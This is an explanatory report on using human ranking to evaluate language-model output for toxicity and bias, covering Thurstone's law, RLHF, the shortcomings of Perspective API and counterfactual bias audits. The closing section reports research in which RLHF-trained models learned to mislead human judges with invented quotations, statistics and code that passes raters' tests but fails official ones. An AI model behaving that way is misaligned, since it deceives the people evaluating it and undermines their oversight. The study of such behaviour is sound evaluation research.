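# Human ranking of AI-generated text for qualities such as toxicity and bias

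## What human ranking is and where it came from

Human ranking is a way of evaluating the output of language models, the systems behind chatbots. People read two or more texts and put them in order by a stated quality. For example, a shop's chatbot might give either of two replies to a customer furious about a late parcel. One reads, "As we have told you twice, it will arrive when it arrives." The other reads, "I'm sorry, I can't make it come sooner, but I can refund the postage." Most readers could immediately say which is more hostile, but few could write a rule that ranks this pair and others like it correctly. A list of rude words wouldn't help, because neither reply contains an insult. A rule against reminding customers of what they already know would catch the first reply, but it would also catch many patient ones.

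A rater is the person who makes such a judgement, and the construct is the quality the evaluation's designers want to measure, here hostility. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two texts and says which has more of the construct. Putting three or more texts in order is ranking in the strict sense, though people also use the word for any method that builds an order out of comparisons. With a rating scale, the rater gives each text its own label or number, say from 1 (not hostile) to 5 (very hostile). Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction between ranking and rating in *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of human feedback on generated text. They add that rankings tend to be easier to collect, and that single scores may fail to separate outputs of similar quality.

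Whichever format the designers choose, they have to define the quality being judged before anyone starts judging. Toxicity usually means rude, hostile or disrespectful language, which would make the curt reply slightly toxic. Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, define toxicity more narrowly, as offensive language that attacks a social group, threatens it, or incites hate or violence against it. The curt reply doesn't attack a group, so it isn't toxic by their definition. Two evaluations of "toxicity" could therefore give different results for this pair without either being wrong.

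### Three things called bias

The word "bias" is more ambiguous. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that they used the word for quite different behaviours, often with no account of who is harmed or how. Some papers used "racial bias" to mean that a system placed African American names closer to unpleasant words, which concerns people mentioned in a text. Others meant that toxicity detectors scored tweets in African-American English as more offensive, which concerns the people writing them. Thirty of the papers cited unfair allocation of things like jobs or credit as a motivation, but only four offered a way to measure or reduce it.

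For someone about to put model outputs in front of raters, three senses of the word matter.

Perceived slant is the degree to which readers see a text as favouring one political side. For example, readers will notice if a summary of a debate on the minimum wage speaks of "a raise for working families" or "a mandate on small businesses". Much of the research on bias in language models leaves out perceived slant. Blodgett and colleagues exclude papers on media bias, and Gallegos and colleagues use "social bias" only for unequal treatment or outcomes between social groups that arise from historical and structural differences in power.

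Stereotyped content attaches a trait to a person because of the group the person belongs to. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (Sojib, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from one of 594 stories that three language models wrote for the study about everyday matters such as careers and online banking. The sentence is warm in tone, but the stereotype is in its first three words. Gallegos and colleagues define stereotyping as a negative generalisation about a group, so a designer using their definition would have to tell raters whether admiring sentences like this one count. A rater can then find the stereotype in a single sentence and compare that sentence with another.

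A rater may be unable to detect unequal treatment of groups from any single text. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, sent four models 80,000 queries about job negotiations on behalf of candidates who differed only in first name and pronouns. Every model recommended higher salary targets for the men, by an average of $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B and $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A rater could not tell that a woman's target was low without knowing what the men were told. Even comparing one man's target with one woman's would reveal almost nothing, because the gaps ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, a man's target drawn at random is higher than a woman's about 54 times in 100 at the low end of that range and about 65 times in 100 at the high end.

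Researchers at OpenAI ran into the same problem with ChatGPT, which can store a user's name. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) points out that a chatbot seems biased if it advises Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor, but another run may reverse the advice. The researchers therefore counted the pairs of answers that fitted a harmful stereotype and subtracted those that ran the other way. The stories that Sojib and colleagues collected also show a pattern only in aggregate, since a single story about a thirty-year-old isn't ageist. When the prompt gave no age, the median protagonist was 30, by a language model's estimate, and only 15 of 198 were 60 or older.

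Finding unequal treatment therefore requires counting, although people can still judge the patterns found. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) collected about 650,000 stories from 23 models and searched them statistically for traits that appeared at least twice as often with one kind of character as with characters overall. They then asked 247 people how much each association reinforced a harmful stereotype. The raters read a statement of each association, such as one linking women to administrative jobs, and did not have to spot it in a story.

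Counting can also produce misleading results. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, with applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The models favoured whichever candidate was listed first as much as they favoured any demographic group. If an audit always listed one group second, the order alone could make the models appear prejudiced against that group.

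### Rater bias and rater disagreement

Slant, stereotypes and unequal treatment are faults in what a model writes, while rater bias is a fault in the measurement. It occurs when something other than the quality being measured systematically shifts raters' judgements. For example, if raters tend to call the longer of two replies more hostile regardless of content, length is biasing them. Rater disagreement means that different raters judge the same texts differently, for any reason.

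Disagreement between raters is a poor measure of their bias. Raters who all favour the longer reply will agree very well because they share that bias. Raters who split over the curt reply may each be judging hostility with care, but differ about how much patience a shop owes its customers.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a model from survey research and psychology to take the mixture apart. They write the label that rater $i$ gives to text $j$ on occasion $t$ as

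$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the true value for the text, $\beta_j$ is error that comes from the text itself, for instance because it is ambiguous, $\rho_i$ is the rater's stable tendency, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is error specific to one rating occasion. In the paper's example, a rater without medical knowledge marks a true claim about vitamin D as false every time, which is $\rho$. Another rater correctly accepts that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then rejects the same claim on a second pass, which is $\sigma$. Averaging over many raters shrinks $\sigma$, and also $\rho$ if the raters' tendencies point in different directions, but it doesn't reduce $\beta$. If a text's length biases all raters in the same way, that bias behaves like $\beta$ because it depends on the text, so using a large panel doesn't remove it.

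For subjective tasks, Chew and colleagues assume that the true value can differ between raters, so some disagreement is information about the raters' views. In a dataset where people judged whether one sentence follows from another, they found evidence of text difficulty, raters' stable tendencies, momentary noise and real differences of interpretation. Judging an insult is much more personal, so the mix of these factors could be quite different for toxicity.

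Momentary changes in a rater can also skew the results systematically. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which concerns human judgements collected for training, treats changes in a rater's state during the work as a structured source of variation, separate from the rater's lasting perspective. For example, if every rater tires towards the end of a session and every session runs in the same order, tired raters will always be judging the same texts.

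### Thurstone's law of comparative judgement

In 1927 the University of Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, which set out a method for deriving measurements from inconsistent choices. The method applied to lifted weights and shades of grey, and equally to handwriting, children's drawings and opinions, which no physical instrument can measure. Thurstone first required the researcher to specify what the observer should compare, which could be any attribute that one specimen can have more of than another.

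Thurstone's starting point was that people contradict themselves. Asked about the same two handwriting specimens on different days, an observer may choose differently, so the excellence that the observer perceives in each specimen must fluctuate. Thurstone defined his scale so that these fluctuations form a bell curve around each specimen's usual value. When two specimens lie far apart, their curves hardly overlap and the better one nearly always wins. When they lie close together, the weaker one often happens to look better, and the choices split. The size of the split then gives the distance:

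$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

$S_1$ and $S_2$ are the positions of the two specimens on the scale, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the spreads of their fluctuations. The correlation $r$ accounts for the observer's mood, since a generous observer may see more merit in both specimens at once. The term $x_{12}$ converts the proportion of choices for specimen 1 into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In the simplest case, Thurstone assumed equal spreads and no correlation. The distance between the specimens is then $\sqrt{2}$ times $x_{12}$, in units of the common spread.

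Suppose 90% of judges find crime A worse than crime B, and 55% find B worse than C. These proportions translate to 1.28 and 0.13, which give distances of about 1.81 and 0.18, so A and B are about ten times as far apart as B and C. If every judge had chosen A over B, the formula would give their order but no finite distance between them. The method therefore needs some pairs that are close enough for judges to disagree.

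The crimes are Thurstone's own example. In another 1927 paper, *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, he gave 266 students all 171 possible pairs from a list of 19 offences and told them to underline the more serious offence in each pair, guessing if they had to. Some students did not know the legal terms, so he handed out definitions. He then used the resulting scale to predict the vote on each pair. He predicted that 83% would rate seduction worse than forgery, and 82% did. Most predictions were within a few percentage points, though occasionally one was off by 8 or 9. Although 56% of the students rated homicide worse than rape, rape finished higher on the scale, because each offence's position also depended on how it compared with the other seventeen. Thurstone thought this discrepancy might just be due to unreliable data.

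Thurstone claimed only to have measured how serious the students thought the crimes were, and he allowed that they might be quite wrong about the actual consequences. Looking back in *The Measurement of Value*, he called the law's unit of measurement "frankly subjective" and contrasted this with its formal checks of internal consistency. Those checks can show that a group's choices fit on a single scale, but not that the scale is right, since a group with a shared prejudice could easily pass them.

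Thurstone's law originally applies to one observer who judges the same pair many times. To use it on a group whose members each judge once, Thurstone had to assume that their perceptions also form a bell curve. He thought this was safe unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices" about the specimens. Readers from opposing parties could easily be split this way over political text.

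### From measuring opinions to training machines

In 2017, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, used human comparisons to solve a problem in machine learning. Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error to earn as much numerical reward as it can. Someone has to write the formula for the reward, but for many goals nobody knows how. The method was meant for goals that people can recognise when they see them but cannot necessarily specify or demonstrate.

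People watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of an agent moving in a simulation or playing a video game. They picked the better clip, called the two equal, or declined to compare them. A neural network learned to assign rewards that would explain these choices, using the Bradley–Terry model, a close relative of Thurstone's law. The agent trained on the predicted rewards while people continued to compare clips. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. On standard robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward.

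Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because, in their experience, people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Their formal test of the two formats replaced the person with a computer that had access to the true reward. Comparisons did much better on the robot tasks, but neither format won consistently in the video games. To account for human error, the reward model assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, however obvious the choice. An agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level of the game Qbert, perhaps because short clips of it are hard to follow.

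Developers of language models soon applied the method to text. Fernandes and colleagues describe projects from 2019 onwards in which people ranked alternative summaries, and later alternative responses to an instruction, and the developers used the rankings to improve the models. The rest of this report is about measurement, which uses people's choices as evidence about the texts. The question also has to be narrower than in training. Developers training a model can ask which reply is better, but a study of hostility has to ask which is more hostile, because the more hostile reply may also be the more useful one.

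## Why automatic scores of toxicity fall short

Paying people to read a chatbot's replies is slow and expensive, so developers have long tried to score the text automatically. The simplest way is a keyword filter, which flags any text that contains a word on a list. Developers have mostly used these filters to clean the web pages that language models learn from. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied a common list of sexual words to web pages that mention named people. The filter removed 4.2% of the sentences about Western women and 2.3% of those about Western men.

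Those percentages don't show that the list was wrong, since pornographic pages may mention women more often. To find out, someone has to read the sentences. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that word lists and simple classifiers had flagged. The researchers picked many of the sentences because automatic systems disagreed on them, so the error rate on ordinary web text could be much lower. The students also had to weigh the harm of removing a sentence against the harm of keeping it, so they may have kept some that they found toxic.

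### How Perspective API worked

For years, Perspective API was the standard tool for improving on word lists. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017 as a free online service to help websites moderate comments. It took a piece of text and returned a score between 0 and 1 for toxicity, and separate scores for attributes such as insult, threat and profanity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably make someone quit the discussion.

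*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) describes how Jigsaw had crowd workers label comments on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten workers labelled each comment, without seeing the conversation around it, and Jigsaw combined their answers into a single label. A neural network then learned which words and combinations of words went with the toxic label, so nobody at Jigsaw wrote a rule for recognising toxic comments. Conversation AI, the research group behind the service, said the first version scored how similar a text was to comments that people had called toxic.

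Researchers soon used Perspective for more than comment sections. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of them, to filter training text in 29, and to measure the tone of online discussion in 50. Another 83 papers tested Perspective against other classifiers or existing labels, and 18 were critiques.

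Hartmann and colleagues found that the public definition did not match the labels. Under the definition, a toxic comment must be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and also likely to drive someone away. The instructions to the crowd workers required only one of the two, covering rude comments and any comment "otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". The curt reply about the late parcel is rude, but a customer who wants the parcel will probably stay and argue, so the reply is toxic under the instructions but not under the definition. Researchers who quoted the definition were describing a different construct from the one the workers had labelled.

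The condition that toxic content makes people leave is doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite a field experiment in which people spent less time on their social media feeds after toxic content was removed, so toxic content seems to keep some readers there longer.

Perspective also scored every text on its own, with no information about who was speaking to whom. Studies collected by Hartmann and colleagues found that it flagged slurs that a group had reclaimed, and replies that argued against hate speech. It missed hateful remarks that readers need background knowledge to recognise. It gave one abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. It also scored only the first 501 characters, so a long chatbot reply that turned insulting in its last paragraph could pass as harmless.

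### Why 0.7 is not more severe than 0.5

Jigsaw meant the score as a probability. Its documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, gives the example of "You are an idiot", which might score 0.8, meaning that 8 out of 10 people would perceive it as toxic. More readers would probably call a text toxic if it scored 0.7 than if it scored 0.5, but the scores don't measure how toxic they would find it.

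For example, nearly everyone would call "You are an idiot" toxic, while perhaps only half of readers would notice the threat in "I know which school your children go to". Perspective would then give the threat the lower score, although anyone who noticed it would find it much worse. A rater who sees both texts and picks the more hostile one is judging the degree of hostility, which Perspective's score doesn't measure.

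Even as a probability, the number is hard to interpret. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, call the scores calibrated, which would mean that about 70% of the texts scoring 0.7 are toxic. Hartmann and colleagues disagree, because Jigsaw adjusted the scores on a set of comments that was half toxic and half harmless. Few real collections look like that. Suppose that 0.7 is the correct probability for the half-toxic set, and that an evaluator's own collection is only 5% toxic but otherwise similar. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a text with this score is toxic are then

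$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 0.12$$

which is a probability of about 11%. Many researchers nevertheless picked a cut-off such as 0.5 or 0.7 and called everything above it toxic, often without reporting which cut-off they had used.

Hartmann and colleagues also report a case where no cut-off would have worked. In 2025, Gervais, Dye and Chin compared Perspective's scores for tweets from the US Congress with the judgements of people who had coded the tweets for incivility. They used a measure called F1, which combines two proportions. Precision, $P$, is the share of flagged tweets that really are uncivil, and recall, $R$, is the share of uncivil tweets that the tool flags:

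$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Perspective's best F1 at any cut-off was 0.33, while a perfect tool scores 1. A tool would get 0.33 if, for instance, two-thirds of its flags were wrong and it missed two-thirds of the uncivil tweets. F1 depends on how common the quality is, so comparing it across collections is risky. If a fifth of the tweets were uncivil, flagging every tweet would also give 0.33.

Researchers who used a toxicity score to measure incivility are partly responsible for this failure. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, by Hede, Agarwal and colleagues, had already found Perspective inadequate for that purpose. In *Profiling digital hate*, Kirchmair, Koban and Matthes (2026) got more useful results from Perspective by using its attributes separately. In 4,000 YouTube comments about the Israel–Hamas war, the identity attack score was a strong predictor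 of intolerance, while the insult and profanity scores were associated with incivility. However, they could only learn this because people had labelled all 4,000 comments by hand.

### Scoring the same texts twice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, which was reasonable because slurs and coded insults change. But it didn't announce every update, and users couldn't keep using an old version. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by rescoring old texts. They started with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web, each split into an opening and a continuation. Researchers give the openings to a language model as prompts and score what it writes next.

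The published scores dated from before September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the unchanged prompts in February 2023, around 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. They report a net fall of 49% in the number of toxic prompts, although the counts in their table, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%.

The same thing happened to HELM, a public benchmark that ranked 37 language models. HELM scored each model's output when it added the model, so its table mixed scores from different versions of Perspective. Rescoring all the outputs in April 2023 changed the share of toxic outputs for 13 models and the rank of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd because its share of toxic outputs fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. This small change affected its rank so much because the models' scores were close together, with only half a percentage point between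 23rd and 31st place after rescoring. The least toxic models hardly moved. The original table was therefore reliable enough to separate the best models from the worst, but not to choose between two in the lower half.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommended that benchmark maintainers keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If those scores have changed, they have to rescore all the earlier models too. Rescoring with Perspective will soon be impossible, because Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that later researchers can compare new tools with it.

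### What happens when developers aim for a low score

Welbl and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, studied what happens when developers try to bring the scores down. Their experiment is from 2021 and used a model with 1.4 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. They tried three methods of making it less toxic, alone and in combination:

- They removed training documents that Perspective scored above a threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left only 22% of the documents.
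- They had the model write up to four continuations of a prompt and kept the first that a separate classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none passed.
- They used a small classifier to steer the model's internal calculations towards harmless text as it wrote.

These methods worked almost perfectly according to Perspective's scores. The original model wrote 25 continuations of each harmless prompt, and for 44% of the prompts, at least one continuation scored as toxic. Using all three methods together reduced this to 1%.

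Welbl and colleagues then had people rate 300 continuations for each setting. At least three raters from a pool of 49 judged whether each continuation added to the toxicity of its prompt. A random sample would have contained hardly any high-scoring texts, so the researchers included more of them and corrected the averages afterwards. The average human rating fell along with the automatic score, so the methods did reduce toxicity, as the Perspective scores had indicated.

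Perspective was much less reliable for individual texts with high scores. Among continuations that it scored above 0.75, raters judged far fewer to be toxic than the scores implied, and the gap grew as the detoxification got stronger. After the strongest detoxification, most of the texts that Perspective marked as likely toxic were false alarms. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered documents, 30.2% of the outputs scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

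As toxic text becomes rarer, a larger share of the texts a classifier flags are harmless, even if the classifier gets no worse. Suppose it catches 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Among 10,000 texts of which 1,000 are toxic, it flags 800 toxic texts and 90 harmless ones, so about nine flags in ten are correct. If detoxification leaves only 50 toxic texts, it flags 40 of them and about 100 harmless ones, so fewer than three flags in ten are correct. A developer who keeps lowering the score from there will mostly remove harmless text.

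Filtering the training data also worsened the model's predictions more for text about and by some groups than others. Welbl and colleagues measured this by the model's loss, which is higher the worse the model predicts a text. The original model predicted sentences about female and male actors about equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, loss rose more for sentences about the women. Among the ethnic groups they tested, text about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest to predict, and its loss rose the most. Loss also rose more for tweets in African-American English, which were already harder to predict, than for tweets in white-aligned English.

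Human raters also cast doubt on a difference between dialects in Perspective's scores. When prompted with tweets, the filtered model wrote at least one continuation that Perspective scored as toxic for 22% of the African-American English prompts and 14% of the others. Raters judged 100 continuations for each dialect and gave average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, a difference well within the margin of error. The sample was small, but Perspective may well have given higher scores because of the dialect.

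Some developers filtered a model's training data with Perspective and then used Perspective to grade the model. Hartmann and colleagues call this circular, because an error in the filter is also an error in the grading. If Perspective wrongly scores harmless text about gay men as abusive, a model that has learned to avoid the subject will get a better grade.

### How much of this is the raters' fault

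These failures don't necessarily show that human judgement is better, because Jigsaw had trained Perspective on human judgements. Some of the faults came from the labels. The crowd workers followed the looser instructions and saw each comment without the conversation around it, so the model could hardly have avoided learning those faults.

Jigsaw also merged at least ten opinions into one label, although people differ systematically about toxicity. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic. Research listed on Perspective API's website found that raters' identities affected how they labelled comments about identity. A new panel given the same instructions and the same isolated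 comments would repeat many of Perspective's mistakes.

Other faults came from the model. An early version scored "I am a gay man" as toxic, which few raters would have done. Rieder and Skop explain that identity words appeared more often in the toxic comments in the training data, so the model learned to treat the words as signs of toxicity. Jigsaw reduced the problem by adding harmless Wikipedia articles containing the same words.

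Welbl and colleagues gave their raters a slightly adapted version of Perspective's own instructions, and the raters still rejected most of the high scores that Perspective gave to text from strongly detoxified models. A difference in definition therefore can't be the main explanation. Jigsaw had trained Perspective on comments from online discussions, and text by a language model may have been too different from them for Perspective to score accurately. Nobody outside Jigsaw can say how much of the over-flagging of African-American English is due to Jigsaw's raters and how much to the model, because Jigsaw never documented who those raters were.

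These studies support the claim that automatic scores should be judged against human judgement, provided that the raters get clear instructions and enough context. They don't show that ranking would have worked better than rating, because Jigsaw's crowd workers and Welbl and colleagues' raters all labelled one text at a time.

### Using an automatic score anyway

Automatic scores are still cheap and fast. Perspective returned a score in about a tenth of a second. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study that used Perspective to score text from the old model GPT-2, reports a free limit of one query per second, or 86,400 texts a day. Welbl and colleagues needed at least 900 human judgements for each setting they tested. Automatic scoring also spares people from reading abuse. Because such text can be distressing, Welbl and colleagues let their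 raters opt out, and some did.

A classifier that evaluators run on their own computers, with the version fixed, will also give the same text the same score every time, which no panel of raters will do, but it will repeat its mistakes too. Detoxify, the most used open alternative to Perspective, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released, and according to its documentation it scores swearing as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent.

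For new evaluations, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with calibrated scores. Calibration also requires human labels from the kind of text under evaluation, since a classifier that works on forum comments may fail on chatbot replies. The same applies to a language model that does the scoring. Evaluators should also have people read some texts with low scores, because checking only the flagged texts reveals false alarms but not replies like "As we have told you twice" that the classifier has let through. They should repeat the check when the developers change the model, because a score that was reliable for a fairly toxic model may mostly produce false alarms for a less toxic one.

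## Deciding whether a task suits human ranking

Suppose the shop with the late parcels wants to know how rude its chatbot's replies are, whether the refunds it offers follow the shop's policy, and whether customers with foreign names get smaller refunds than others. A panel of ordinary readers could compare replies for rudeness in an afternoon. To check the refunds, they would need the policy and the customer's order, and comparing two replies would add little because a refund either follows the policy or breaks it. Judging individual replies would not show whether names affect refunds, because that requires comparing refunds across many customers.

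Four questions help to tell such tasks apart before anyone pays for raters.

1. Can a rater perceive the quality in what the evaluator shows them? Rudeness is there in the words of a reply. Whether the chatbot looked up the order before answering is not.
2. Can raters order the texts on it as one quality? "More hostile" names one quality, while "better" may combine accuracy, tone and length, which raters will weigh differently.
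3. Is a relative answer enough for the decision? To choose between two chatbots, the shop only needs to know which is less hostile. To decide whether to launch either of them, it has to know whether the less hostile one is acceptable.
4. Do the raters have the knowledge and the time? Most people can compare the tone of two letters about a pension in a minute, but finding the error in one of them may take a specialist an hour.

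A task that gets a "no" may still suit ranking if designers show raters the source document, split a broad quality into narrower ones, include a text of known quality as a reference point, or hire experts.

### Eight tasks compared

The answers below are rules of thumb for the usual case.

| Task | Perceptible? | One quality? | Relative answer enough? | Knowledge and time? | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
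| Severity of insult | Yes, given the conversation | Yes | Yes, for comparing models | Most readers who know the slang | Ranking |
| Perceived slant | Yes in wording, less so in omissions | Yes, on a single issue | Usually | Readers from both sides | Ranking |
| Summary quality | Only beside the original | No: accuracy, coverage and clarity | Yes, for choosing a model | Time to read the original | Fact check, then a ranking for each part |
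| Prose style | Yes | Roughly, though tastes differ | Yes | The intended readers | Ranking |
| Factual accuracy | Rarely | Roughly, though some errors matter more | No | Sources, often expertise | Checking each claim |
| Unequal treatment by name or group | No | Yes | No: the size of the gap matters | Skill in reading doesn't help | Counterfactual test |
| Legal compliance | Partly | No: many separate requirements | No: the better text may still be unlawful | Lawyers with the facts of the case | Legal review |
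| Working code | Rarely, by reading | Mostly | No | Programmers with test cases | Running tests |

Severity of insult is the easiest quality for people to rank, and automatic toxicity scores measure it badly. Perceived slant is nearly as easy, but readers who don't know the subject won't notice when an article favours one side by leaving things out. Even for tasks at the bottom of the table, people can rank outputs on a secondary quality, such as which of two working programs is easier to read.

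Designers may find it hard to predict whether raters will treat two qualities as separate. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, had five people judge 73 responses. The designers considered refusing a request and not flattering the user to be separate qualities. The raters treated them as nearly the same, while four language models acting as judges distinguished them. The raters also agreed much less about severity than about a yes-or-no verdict. Average kappa between pairs of raters, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when raters always agree, was 0.21 for severity on a five-point scale and 0.58 for the verdict. The panel was small and knew the study's hypotheses, so its ratings can't show how people in general would judge the responses. But a designer who wants two separate scores should run a pilot to see whether raters can produce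 them.

Raters sometimes have no real preference among the texts they are asked to rank. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, identical content received ratings across the entire scale. The paper suggests that people often have no real preference between routine factual answers or stock greetings, and that when they judge "quality", they may go by whichever aspect they happen to notice. Showing some raters the same pair twice, some time apart, would reveal this with little extra work. If their choices flip about half the time, there is little point in computing a ranking from them.

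### Why raters cannot spot unequal treatment

A rater can't see bias in a single text when the bias is a difference in how often something appears across many texts. Suppose an evaluator gives a chatbot the records of 500 job candidates and asks it to write two references for each, one under a man's name and one under a woman's. The chatbot calls the candidate "outstanding" in 300 of the men's references and 250 of the women's. All 1,000 letters may be warm and fluent, and a rater who reads a woman's reference without that word has no reason to object, because 200 of the men's references don't contain it either.

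Counting the words reveals it, provided that there are enough letters. If the letters are independent, the standard error of the difference, roughly the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{500} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{500}} \approx 0.031$$

The observed gap of 0.10 is more than three times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 20 letters per group, the standard error would be about 0.16, and the same gap could easily be due to chance.

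This is a counterfactual test. The evaluator changes only the name or group in each prompt, gives each output a score $s$, and averages the differences over $n$ cases:

$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(s_i^{A} - s_i^{B}\right)$$

The score can be anything relevant, such as a recommended salary or the number of words of praise. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), which tested how language models prioritise emergency patients, shows how to build the pairs. It changed the patient's gender and first name but kept the complaint, vital signs, medical history, medications and allergies. It left out cases such as pregnancy and prostate complaints, where the swap would be medically implausible. Further versions changed only the gender, so that "Keisha" became a 59-year-old man, or only the name, so that Keisha became Aaliyah, another name from the study's list for Black women. If replacing Keisha with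 Aaliyah changes the answer as much as changing Keisha's gender does, gender is probably not the cause.

Language models often change their answers when a prompt is reworded, even if its meaning stays the same. *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore argues that evaluators should compare the effect of swapping a name or gender with the effect of such rewording. In its tests, the differences after changing the gender were often no larger than those from rewording.

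*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found something similar by running the same prompts twice. The model ministral-3 changed its answer on whether to give a strong opioid in 16.0% of the repeats, but in only 8.6% of the cases where a new name signalled a different identity. The prompts with new names used the same random seed as the originals, while the repeats used a different one. Sharing a seed tends to make answers more alike, so these figures don't rule out a small effect of identity.

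The choice of names can also create a bias or hide one. In the same study, the model gemma3 rated patients of other identities 0.133 points higher on average than a white man called Greg Baker. The difference was 0.010 when the comparison was with another white man, Todd Walsh. An audit that used only Greg Baker might have reported that the model treats white men differently, when most of the effect came from one name. Evaluators therefore need several names for each group.

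Raters can still do the scoring in a counterfactual test. For the job references, the evaluator could hide names and pronouns and ask raters which of two letters about the same record is stronger. If the names made no difference, the men's letters would win about half the time. If they won 54% of the time, the evaluator would need about 600 comparisons to put that result two standard errors above an even split.

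People can also judge whether a difference between answers matters. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025), graders compared pairs of answers to questions that differed in the patient's identity. In 91% of the pairs, they thought the answers should have been the same, and the study reports a bias rate of 26%. The graders could see the differences because the researchers showed them the two answers side by side. Two answers can still differ by chance, so a bias rate is easier to interpret when compared with the rate for pairs of answers to the same question.

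### Judging answers that raters cannot check

A rater can read a factual claim or a computer program and still be unable to tell whether it is right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. This is the kind of training that taught the simulated robot to do backflips.

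They set up two tasks and had people judge answers to 250 questions for each:

- In the reading task, 35 people, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct.
- In the programming task, ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could write their own tests and run them.

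The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words. A rater reading 250 words a minute could finish about a fifth of a passage in the time allowed.

The researchers compared small models, with about 7 billion parameters, before and after the training. For the reading task, they trained one version on judgements of similar arguments and another on general preferences between chatbot replies.

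| Setting | Wrong judgements, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general training | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, so the readers did only slightly better than chance before the models were trained and, in one setting, worse than chance afterwards. People approved of the trained models' answers more often, although these were hardly more accurate. The readers used their full three minutes and the programmers wrote slightly more tests, so the raters hadn't become lazy. The trained models had become better at inventing quotations and statistics, and at writing programs that passed the few simple tests a rater would try. In one example, the trained model's program passed all the rater's tests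 but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its error was easier to find.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that ordinary training caused this. They found that the original code cut each passage to 482 tokens during training, so the model usually couldn't work out the right answer. The program that rewarded its arguments wasn't given the passage. Under those conditions, the model could learn little except how to sound convincing.

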